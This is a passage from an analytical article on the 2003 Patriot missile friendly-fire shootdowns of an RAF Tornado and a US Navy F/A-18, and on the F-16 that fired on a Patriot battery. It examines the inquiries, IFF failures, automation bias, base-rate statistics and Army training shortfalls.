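In both shootdowns the soldiers believed they were facing a missile, and that belief changed which rules applied. UPI (2003) described three standing conditions for a Patriot crew. "Weapons free" let them fire at any target they had not positively identified as friendly, and "weapons tight" only at one that the system had positively identified as hostile. "Weapons hold", the strictest, required a specific order, except in self-defense. A returning friendly jet would not normally qualify for that exception,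 but a missile diving at the battery would. A crew that mistook a jet for a missile could therefore be permitted to fire when it otherwise would not have been.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of Royal Air Force (RAF) jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* identifies the pilot as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main and the navigator as Flight Lieutenant David Williams. The jet had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it at 02:48 local time on 23 March (22 March GMT), killing both men instantly.

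The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the fullest official account, summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board worked in parallel with US Army investigators and had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

Patriot's computer classifies a track by comparing its flight with criteria that people entered beforehand. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and ZG710 met them when it began to descend. The jet's path evidently also pointed at the battery, because the symbol on the crew's display showed a missile coming directly toward them.

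*Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004) puts the start of the descent at 23,000 feet, which means the jet had lost about 5,000 feet when the missile hit. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT master's thesis, describes the maneuver as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives toward the runway. The British board said only that ZG710 had followed the published speed and height procedures. On either description, a normal return to base could match the stored profile of an attack.

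The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. As The Times noted, Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war. The Army could not be certain of that in advance, and narrower criteria would have raised the chance of missing an unfamiliar weapon. But criteria broad enough to cover threats worldwide also produced more false alarms, and most of the aircraft overhead were friendly.

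### Why no IFF reply reached the battery

The Patriot system's Mode 4 interrogator was working throughout the engagement, but it queried the track and received no reply. The board concluded that the fault was in the Tornado, most likely a failed power supply, and that the cockpit might not have displayed the failure.

Several people had a chance to discover the fault earlier. The ground crew tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started but tested no other mode. An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier air defense missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and reported nothing wrong with ZG710. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times, but correctly set switches do not prove that a transponder is replying. The board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any IFF query during the mission.

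McCarthy suggests that the Rapier unit may have had a fault of its own, or may have failed to query the jet or to notice the missing reply. He also points out that controllers commonly query aircraft entering controlled airspace. Any controller who noticed that the jet did not reply could have warned the crew by radio. Procedures existed for returning with a failed IFF set, but Main and Williams had no reason to use them because they did not know theirs had failed.

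The battery could not use a second mode because nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted this as a contributory factor, and McCarthy thinks Mode 1 would have provided a second check. The missing codes were a serious gap in the battery's defenses against error, but loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1. The lack of any confirmed reply during the mission makes it quite likely that a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, including both modes.

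The computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the features for identifying hostile missiles, and the board found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The crew could therefore mistake a missile symbol and a failed IFF query for two independent warnings, even though the failed query had helped produce the symbol.

### One minute and a radio relay

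The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without the usual connection to its battalion. The word does not refer to how the missiles were fired. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach battalion headquarters by radio relay through a nearby battery, which had its own voice and data links.

The crew therefore relied mainly on their own radar and interrogator, which showed a fast, descending track with no IFF reply. They had no shared air picture to show that a pair of Tornados was returning. The board thought that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

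The crew had about one minute to decide. Bertuccelli roughly estimated that a Patriot crew needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify a target, so this step alone could have taken the whole minute. McCarthy judges that the relay was too slow for the crew to ask battalion headquarters about the track and get an answer in time.

The Times also put the jet about 16 miles from the battery, "one minute's flying time", when the missile hit. That would require a speed of 960 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound and implausible for a jet returning to its base. The minute is more likely the time the crew had to decide. Accounts differ on where the battery was. McCarthy places it near Camp Doha in Kuwait and The Times on the Iraqi border, while the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that it was protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait.

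The board found that if the crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed. But if the track had been a real missile, each second of delay would have increased the danger to the radar and the people around it. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

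The battery's firing mode is uncertain. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The British board did not name the mode, but described a crew that had to decide whether to engage and then launched a missile. This fits semi-automatic mode better, though a crew in automatic mode would also have had to decide whether to stop the machine.

Automation bias partly fits this case, because the crew accepted the computer's incorrect label. However, they had no second source they could consult quickly, and waiting, the one reliable check, went against their training. Their decision was not just a lapse of individual judgement, because the Army had taught them to rely on the label.

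### What the British inquiry blamed

The board identified eight contributory factors. Five concerned the Patriot force and three the aircraft or the organisation of the airspace.

| Contributory factor | What the board found | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | Too broad for the threat from Iraq | Patriot |
| Rules of engagement | Not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft | Patriot |
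| Firing doctrine and training | Emphasized speed and trust, with too little on false alarms and local threats | Patriot |
| Autonomous operation | Left the crew without the wider air picture | Patriot |
| Patriot IFF procedures | No Mode 1 codes in the battery's system | Patriot |
| The Tornado's IFF | A fault unknown to its crew | Air |
| Routing and airspace control | Return procedures took no account of the batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire | Air |
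| Orders and instructions | Misleading guidance on flying without IFF | Air |

The seventh factor contradicts an early explanation that put more of the blame on the aircrew. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a report that the Tornado had failed to return through a zone reserved for friendly aircraft. The board found that ZG710 had followed the published speed and height procedures and that different procedures might have sent it on another route.

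American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported US Central Command's much shorter explanation, that a failure of the jet's transponder had led Patriot to misidentify it. Investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and nobody was charged or disciplined. On the same day in May 2004, the British defense minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and named the transponder, the broad criteria and the weak rules of engagement.

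The two governments agreed on the crew's conduct and on the failed transponder. Central Command was right that a working Mode 4 reply would have saved the jet, but narrower criteria might have too. A broken transponder was also foreseeable. According to Government Executive, an Army lessons-learned briefing said that electronic identification had "low reliability" and that exercises in the region had already shown this. An air defense force that expects many friendly aircraft not to reply needs other protection for them, and this battery had very little.

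The Times called the Patriot crew inexperienced, but the board called them fully trained. Both could be true, since a new crew can complete every required course. The board criticized what the courses had taught.

### A safety-engineering analysis

McCarthy re-examined the loss with a method that his supervisor, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, developed. It treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the conditions needed to prevent the accident, identifies the person or organisation responsible for maintaining each one, and asks why they did not do so. Many accident investigations instead look for a chain of failures, each causing the next, and often stop at the last person who made a mistake.

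The method focuses on what each person believed about the system they were controlling. The Tornado crew believed their transponder worked. Their air wing relied on the check before take-off and assumed the crew would learn of any later fault. The Patriot crew believed Mode 4 was enough to identify a friendly aircraft. McCarthy suggests that battalion headquarters may have allowed the battery to work without its data link for the same reason.

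All four groups were therefore relying on one device, and when it failed, none of them had a dependable way to tell that it had failed. This explains how decisions that were each reasonable left the jet with almost no protection.

McCarthy also holds the levels above the battery responsible. Battalion headquarters could have sent narrower missile criteria by voice over the relay for the crew to type into the computer. The U.S. Army's September 2003 information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* suggests one reason why nobody did this. Soldiers generally knew little about the preset data in their systems, including where it came from and how it affected the fighting.

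Above the battalion, separate commands controlled the air campaign and the Army's ground-based air defenses. Each command had liaison officers at the other, but the approach to Ali Al Salem still took the jets within range of a battery whose crew did not know they were coming. McCarthy also holds the combined headquarters in Qatar responsible, because it had authority over both commands and could have made them coordinate.

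McCarthy describes putting the battery into service without its communications equipment as a conscious choice to protect nearby troops from ballistic missiles. The troops needed that protection, since Iraq was firing missiles at Kuwait. But of the decisions made, this one had the clearest alternative. The crew could have engaged ballistic missiles while holding fire against supposed anti-radiation missiles, at least until they could see the wider air picture. That would have put the battery's own radar at greater risk but reduced the risk to every friendly jet descending nearby.

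McCarthy's recommendations include independent checks of IFF codes, more queries during each flight, and training that prepares crews to overrule the computer's classification. The thesis takes its facts about the accident mostly from the British summary and a Pentagon review, so it mostly reorganizes known evidence. It also doesn't rank its recommendations. Better training in overruling the computer would have helped this crew only if they had had the time or information to recognize the mistake.

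### The F-16 that fired back

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf in central Iraq. AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reported that the missile destroyed the battery's radar, while other accounts say it damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt.

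A search radar normally sweeps past an aircraft at intervals. Before a battery fires, its radar has to lock on and follow the target more closely, and a warning receiver in the aircraft can detect the change. The receiver may also indicate the type of radar, but it cannot show whether the operators intend to fire. A pilot who waits to find out may have only seconds left to escape, so pilots treat a lock as the start of an attack.

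The loss of the Tornado had also shown that a friendly Patriot battery could kill aircrew. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes one reaction to the damage: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." Lieutenant Nathan White, the F/A-18 pilot who died the following week, had mentioned Patriot batteries as a worry in his last e-mail, according to UPI.

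The F-16 pilot believed the radar had targeted his aircraft, but it is not clear whether he thought the radar was Iraqi. If he did, he misidentified the battery. If he recognized it as a Patriot, he misjudged the crew's intentions, though the battery may still have been a danger to him.

Government Executive reported that the crew had left the system operating automatically while they took cover, and that it misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, no operator was at the console to notice the error or cancel an engagement, a safeguard that automatic mode depends on.

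Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was at the battery when the explosion happened, recalled in an article republished by the AI Incident Database that everyone thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them. The soldiers did not know that the fire came from their own side, so they could not have radioed the pilot to explain.

No account explains why the Patriot did not fire first. One possible reason is that commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, a precaution Hawley dates to after the Tornado's loss. A battery on standby could still track and target an aircraft automatically, but it could not launch.

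### Lieutenant White's F/A-18

Two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk at about 11:30 on the night of 2 April, according to the first estimate in AFP's *Patriot missile may have downed missing warplane* (2003). Patriot batteries near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, were protecting the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced.

White radioed that he saw two missiles launch. He tried to evade them, but they destroyed his jet in less than 10 seconds, his father later said. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a network news report, includes this account and several passages from Central Command's published summary. The other pilot returned safely.

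Central Command's summary and Hawley's later account both say that the soldiers believed they were defending against a ballistic missile. The two accounts differ on what the radar had found and what the commander meant to do.

| Question | Central Command's summary, as reported in the press | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What did the batteries detect? | White's jet, which they mistook for a missile | A false missile track caused by radar interference |
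| What did the command center order? | That the targeted battery go to "launch status" | That the batteries bring their launchers to "ready" |
| Why? | To launch quickly against the supposed missile | To prepare for a possible launch |
| Which mode? | Not reported | Automatic, with the launchers on standby |
| What happened to those responsible? | No disciplinary action | A board of inquiry recommended a reprimand |

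#### How one mistake became three reports

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official sequence of events. A battery identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and informed the command center, which also marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the fighting, detected the jet and also mistook it for a missile. Its crew concluded that it was heading for them and the unit they were protecting.

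These reports made the two crews and the command center more confident. Central Command found that all three came to believe they had detected the same hostile missile and that it was a direct threat. The first battery's warning led the center to expect a missile, and the second battery's report seemed to confirm it.

The second radar's report should have added much confidence only if its errors were independent of the first's. If the same interference affected both radars, two reports may have been hardly more reliable than one.

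According to Hawley, radar interference produced the missile track, and there was no real object behind it. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. As it neared the point where the ballistic missile should have been, the seeker searched for a target and found White's jet. In this account the soldiers did not mistake an F/A-18 for a missile, and Hawley doubts they knew they had engaged an aircraft.

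Central Command did not explain how so many people could have confused a ballistic missile with a much slower fighter, a problem The Washington Post noticed. Hawley's explanation avoids this problem because, if the track was false, its speed need not have resembled the jet's. But Central Command's version explains more simply why the missiles went toward White. Hawley's long experience with Patriot gives his account considerable weight, but he published it 14 years after the event.

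Observations from the war make either version technically plausible. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic problems with the upgraded Patriot had contributed to White's death. In the article that the AI Incident Database republished, he described operators seeing false missile targets on their screens. Some corresponded to nothing in the sky, and others were friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as ballistic missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* also describes false Patriot detections in the 1991 Gulf War.

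The difference affects which safeguards could have worked. If the batteries were tracking White's jet, an IFF reply or a call to an air controller might have exposed the mistake. If the track matched no real object, there was no transponder to reply, and the lack of a reply would have been consistent with a real missile.

Soldiers could also have asked whether anyone had seen Iraq launch a missile, but the lack of a warning would not have ruled out a launch. The U.S. Army information paper lists failures to receive early warning of ballistic missiles over Link 16 and another network. It also notes that in Kuwait, Patriot would probably be the only system to detect a short-range missile.

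They might have been more suspicious if they had known how often other crews were seeing false tracks. The same paper found that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not shared information about the anomalies they experienced. Better radar software alone would not have fixed this organisational failure.

#### The order to bring the launchers to ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted each target checked again before a battery fired. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. The computer could choose a target and prepare the engagement, but no missile would launch until someone gave what was in effect the crew's consent to fire by switching a launcher back to ready.

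When the false track appeared, the tactical director at the battalion's command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to be prepared. But the batteries below him were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher ready would engage at once. The director either did not know their mode or forgot it under pressure.

The Washington Post reported that the command center had ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary, as reproduced by NBC News Clone, is closer to Hawley's account. According to the summary, the center ordered the battery to launch status, and two missiles were launched. But Central Command added that the staff had to launch quickly, which suggests that they intended to fire. Hawley and Central Command therefore largely agree on the order but disagree on its purpose.

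If the director intended to shoot, the standby arrangement worked as its designers wanted, because a person looked at the target and approved the engagement, although he was wrong to approve it. If he intended only to prepare, the arrangement kept a person involved but let him authorize a launch through an ordinary preparatory order without realizing it. A semi-automatic system with a separate command to fire would have avoided this ambiguity, but it would have been slower against a real ballistic missile.

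The summary also found that someone had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. There were therefore further steps at which a person might have delayed the shot, although the published account did not specify which were missed.

The director could have prevented the launch by leaving the launchers on standby or by confirming the batteries' mode before giving the order. A battery crew who understood the consequence of his order could have questioned it or switched out of automatic mode first. Any of them could have done this without knowing that the track was false, as long as they knew that launchers made ready in automatic mode would fire.

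#### Could anyone have aborted the missiles?

A Patriot operator can destroy an interceptor in flight, so there was still a chance to save White. According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry believed there was enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement. It recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not stopping it.

Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. White's account of the timing supports Hawley's view. The people on the ground had less than 10 seconds from the moment White saw the launches. In that time, if the director had not meant to fire, he would have had to realize what had happened, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and then get an abort order to the right operator.

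Central Command announced in December 2004, 20 months after the shootdown, that it would take no disciplinary action. Hawley's story could still be true, because commanders can reject a board's recommendation. White's father, a former combat pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not want anyone punished.

The case for automation bias is stronger here than with the Tornado. Several people accepted the system's missile track, and the apparent agreement of two batteries made them less likely to question it. But if Hawley is right about the director's intentions, the final launch resulted instead from mode confusion, in which an operator gives a command that would be safe in one mode while the system is in another. Less trust in the computer's classification might not have prevented that mistake, because the director could have doubted the track and still called the launchers to ready as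 a precaution.

### Restrictions during the war

At first, US commanders defended their precautions. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* that his forces had taken every measure to avoid friendly fire, but that battlefield conditions sometimes kept them from eliminating the risk. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the Los Angeles Times that if Patriot crews could not tell missiles from airplanes, they needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

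Hawley describes two successive restrictions. After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered the launchers onto standby but let the system remain in automatic mode. After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from engaging any target, even in self-defense, without its specific authorization for each shot. This was stricter than the "weapons hold" condition that UPI described, because it removed the self-defense exception under which the crew had fired on the Tornado.

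The evidence for a formal ban on automatic mode is weaker. Trench Art, drawing on the air-power historian Benjamin Lambeth, reports that after the F/A-18 incident commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which had proved more reliable. Hawley's account supports a restriction with a similar effect, since batteries needed outside permission to fire, but it does not establish a ban on the mode itself. The Army briefing that Government Executive obtained in July 2003 drew on the war to recommend manual operation, but it does not prove that commanders had ordered it during the fighting.

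The final restriction protected friendly aircraft but considerably weakened missile defense. A tactical ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to request and receive permission from another headquarters, and Hawley concluded that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot batteries did not fire again during the invasion. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that they needed to stop, so the coalition did not learn whether permission would have come in time.

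## Why the Patriot force was prone to these errors

The investigations of 2003 and 2004 mostly reconstructed what each Patriot crew saw and did. Two wider inquiries examined why the whole force was so prone to such errors. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Psychologists at the Army Research Laboratory then studied how the Army had prepared its crews.

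### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board (2005) published a short summary of a classified report. Its task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon. The task force called Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the ninth probably succeeded. The task force conceded that these missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Iraqi Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

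The summary is less definite about the friendly-fire incidents. It describes a complex chain of failures in each, with too little data at many points to establish exact causes. It does state that the F-16 pilot mistook the Patriot battery for an enemy one, which other accounts leave open. Despite the limited data, the task force found three shortfalls that it thought the Pentagon could correct.

Mode 4, the encrypted IFF query, had "performed very poorly". The task force was not surprised, because US forces had seen the same thing in many training exercises, but it was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports a possible reason from Coyle, the former Pentagon weapons tester, who thought the Pentagon had never treated IFF as an important program in the way it treats large and expensive weapons.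 That is plausible, since IFF works only if every service and ally maintains compatible equipment, and no single program suffers all the consequences when it fails. But Coyle's observation is general and does not show who decided to leave Mode 4 as it was.

The task force also found that Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not share a common picture of the sky. They lacked the links and software to exchange data and match their tracks, although planners tended to assume they did this routinely. A battery could therefore be "very much alone", with its own battalion headquarters as its closest connection. This fits the case of the battery that shot down the Tornado, which had only a radio relay. It fits the loss of the F/A-18 less well because, according to Central Command, the Patriot units were in contact and still made the same mistake. Information from outside the Patriot force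 would have been more useful. Coyle told SpaceNews that commanders should have informed the batteries which aircraft were likely to fly over them, and he took their failure to do so as a sign that they gave Patriot little importance.

The third shortfall was that the Army operated Patriot largely automatically and had trained operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design. But in Iraq, the crews faced nine missiles in 30 days, among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. As with Aegis on Vincennes, that may be true, but the design could still be at fault, because the Army was using Patriot in conditions the design did not suit.

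To correct this, the task force wanted operators to have more control over engagements, with new software, displays and training to support them. Coyle agreed and thought this could be done without adding much time. But the benefit also depends on fixing the first two shortfalls. An operator who has only the computer's label and an unanswered IFF query can delay a shot, but he has little basis for deciding whether to fire.

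### Two engagements in eleven

The best-known statistic about Patriot in Iraq comes from the Army Research Laboratory's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it. The paper counted 11 engagements by US units, of which nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two (18 percent) destroyed friendly jets. Because the count is small, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The rate also depends on what counts as an engagement. The Defense Science Board's list of briefings includes one on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests that crews fired at least 15 volleys. If each friendly jet was shot down by one volley, the rate per volley would be at most 13 percent.

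The 18 percent does not mean that Patriot shot down 18 percent of the friendly aircraft it saw. It is the share of engagements that hit friends, and it depends on the number of enemy missiles as well as on the accuracy of the system. If N is the number of friendly sorties, p the chance that any one of them ends in a shootdown, and M the number of enemy missiles engaged, then

share of engagements that hit friends = Np / (Np + M)

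The Defense Science Board put the number of friendly flights at 41,000, which matches the Army's 2004 announcement, and the number of missiles at nine. It gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1, though its figures come to about 4,560 to 1.

| Friendly sorties shot down | Expected shootdowns | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2.05 | 19% |
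| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The third row is close to what happened. A system that does not fire on 99.995 percent of friendly sorties can still make nearly a fifth of its engagements against friendly aircraft, because friendly sorties far outnumber enemy missiles. The Army had prepared Patriot for a war with far more enemy missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two shootdowns would have been about 0.2 percent of engagements.

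The broken IFF mattered because a jet in the Tornado's position was in danger only if it both flew like a missile and failed to reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 sortie in 200 flies like a missile at some point and that IFF fails on 1 in 100. If the two are independent, both happen on 1 sortie in 20,000. If IFF instead fails on 1 in 10, both happen on 1 in 2,000, or about 20 sorties over the whole war.

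Whether the crews should have held their fire depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as well as on the base rate. On these figures, a target that Patriot engaged had about an 81 percent chance of being a real missile. If failing to engage a ballistic missile is about a hundred times as harmful as hitting a friend, firing is justified when the chance that the target is a missile is only about 1 percent. A commander who accepted that ratio could still order crews to fire while expecting to hit a friend in almost one engagement in five.

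But the 18 percent combines two kinds of target with very different error rates. Ten of the 11 engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and one of those was wrong. The remaining engagement was against a supposed anti-radiation missile that was actually the Tornado. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces, so every such label during the war was false. Missing an anti-radiation missile would also have done less harm than missing a ballistic missile. It might have destroyed a radar and killed a few soldiers, a loss similar in scale to a jet and its crew, although the area behind the radar would then have had less protection from ballistic missiles. If missing an anti-radiation missile is about as harmful as shooting down a friendly jet, firing makes sense only when the target is more likely than not to be a missile. The case for firing quickly was therefore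 strong for ballistic missiles and weak for anti-radiation missiles, yet the Army taught its crews to trust both labels equally and respond to them equally fast.

The calculation counts all 41,000 sorties, but many never crossed a Patriot battery's coverage. If only a tenth did, the two shootdowns came from 4,100 sorties, or about 1 in 2,000, and Patriot's error rate per sortie was ten times what the table implies. The share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft would still be 2 in 11. But several batteries could detect the same aircraft, and each might have to classify it more than once. The Defense Science Board wrote of possible observations "in the millions". Multiplying its 41,000 flights by its 60 batteries gives about 2.5 million, though no flight passed all 60.

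A shootdown rate also understates how often the computer was wrong, since operators in Iraq saw it label friendly aircraft that nobody fired on as ballistic missiles. If the F/A-18 was shot down because a missile followed a false track, as Hawley believes, the system did not misclassify a friendly aircraft. The chance of such an accident depends on how long the radars run, how much they interfere with each other, and how many aircraft are nearby.

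The Defense Science Board used large numbers to explain how very unlikely failures could still kill people. The danger was also foreseeable from those numbers, because the coalition planned its own sorties and expected to control the sky. According to the Los Angeles Times, no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, and Coyle asked why Patriot batteries were shooting at aircraft at all. The crews believed they were shooting at missiles, but commanders could still have used the fact that, with no enemy aircraft flying, any aircraft the computer mistook for a missile was almost certainly friendly.

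### Warnings from earlier tests

Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once it had permission to start, Safeguard's computer ran nearly the whole battle, which was reasonable for the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are more kinds of object and more of them are hard to identify.

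Hawley's studies before 1984 found that Patriot's rules for engaging aircraft were "brittle", meaning they worked in ordinary situations but failed in unusual ones. When the Army fielded the system in January 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That policy changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Scuds arrived too fast for semi-automatic operation and crews switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the result. Hawley had also heard anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft in that war.

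In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against reliance on the automatic mode, and tried without success to persuade Patriot's developers and trainers. The paper remained unpublished, but *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994) soon addressed the subject in print for an Army research institute. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

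Hawley has an interest in this account because it vindicates him, but other evidence supports its main point. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot engaged the wrong targets in at least two Pentagon exercises before the war. In one of them, in March 2000, it targeted friendly aircraft twice. Daniel Kirby, an Army officer at Fort Bliss in Texas from 2001 to 2005, later declared that the Army had known of documented Patriot failures before the F/A-18 was lost, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Kirby is not a neutral witness either, because by then he worked for Raytheon, which submitted his statement to support its argument that the Army knew of the problems. But Hawley worked for the Army, and he reached a similar conclusion from its records.

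Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown the automatic engagement logic misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and neither the training courses nor the procedures that crews followed in battle included information about it. Developers looked for further technical solutions, including artificial intelligence and ways to recognise aircraft that do not answer IFF. Meanwhile, the Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's errors, without ever testing whether they could.

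Hawley gives several reasons why the test results had so little effect. Testers usually described trouble with operators as a training issue that the Army could deal with later, but nobody did. Army rules also treated soldiers' performance as a support matter rather than part of the system's performance. At a later test in 2006, Hawley noticed that the Army also followed up on training faults less strictly than on equipment faults. The program manager had to produce a plan to correct any equipment fault that a test exposed, and an evaluator monitored his progress. When a test exposed a fault in training, the evaluator could only inform the commands responsible, which did not have to respond.

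Hawley also criticizes his own profession. For 20 years, the Army's human-factors specialists had assessed Patriot's controls, displays and symbols much as they would have assessed those of a manually operated weapon. They did not discuss the operators' shrinking control over the system or the greater expertise the operators needed. Their Patriot assessments never mentioned the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, although their field had discussed it widely for years.

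This evidence shows that the Army knew Patriot misclassified targets, but it shows less clearly how serious the problem looked at the time. Hawley's 2007 report gives no error rate for the tests. An officer who read of two misclassified targets in a large exercise might reasonably have thought such errors were rare. He would have seen the danger only by scaling the errors up to the number of friendly flights in a real war.

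### Drills and short training

The Army Research Laboratory's study began with an e-mail from Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air defenders. He asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about what he called an "absolute trust in automation" and about operators who did not seem to take in what their displays showed. He also wanted to know how the force had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading the inquiry records, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

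*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) repeats the Army inquiry's verdict that Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The inquiry had criticised the Army for teaching rote drills instead of judgement. Drills suit tasks such as setting up a launcher, where the steps always come in the same order, but in an air battle the right step depends on what is happening. An operator can pass a test on every separate task without understanding the battle as a whole. Crews and their commanders took mastery of the drills as proof that the crews were ready for combat.

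The training was also short. Hawley and colleagues estimated the time it took to qualify from conversations with people who knew each system.

| Position | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US civilian air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

More than half of the American enlisted course covered maintenance. Israeli operators trained only to fight the air battle, and anyone who failed a periodic examination came off alert duty at once. The US Army expected people to master a difficult job in less than a third of the time that two comparable organisations allowed. This comparison does not show that longer courses prevent friendly fire, since the organisations differ in many other ways, and Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the Israelis or the civilian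 controllers have found the right length.

Soldiers did not stay long enough after qualifying to become experts. Hawley found that the Army's assignment system tended to put inexperienced people in the positions that controlled engagements, both in the battery's control van and at battalion headquarters. According to Hawley, the Army had reduced the training and experience of its crews after 1991 because it believed a more automated system needed less skill. In 2014, the DOT&E test office was still calling Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

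### The job that automation left over

Automation often does not reduce the need for skill, even though it gives the operator less to do from minute to minute. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) explains why. Engineers tend to automate whatever a machine can do and leave the remaining tasks to people, and those tasks may not add up to a sensible job. An operator may have nothing to do for hours and then have to take over at the most difficult moment, without having followed how the situation developed. The paper cites research which found that even highly motivated people struggle to monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

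The operator also needs to understand how the machine's inputs lead to its outputs in order to recognise when it is wrong. For example, a crew member who does not know that a jet in a steep descent can resemble an anti-radiation missile cannot doubt a missile label on that basis. Operators of manual systems learn such things by doing the work, but operators of automated systems must be taught them, and the Army did not teach Patriot crews the system's known weaknesses.

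Patriot's design added to the difficulty because, in automatic mode, it gave operators few ways to influence an engagement without stopping it altogether. Hawley sees the launcher arrangement that preceded the F/A-18's loss as an attempt to gain that kind of influence by using a switch that engineers had provided for another purpose. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the regulations require of the crew.

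### Does "automation bias" explain the crews' conduct?

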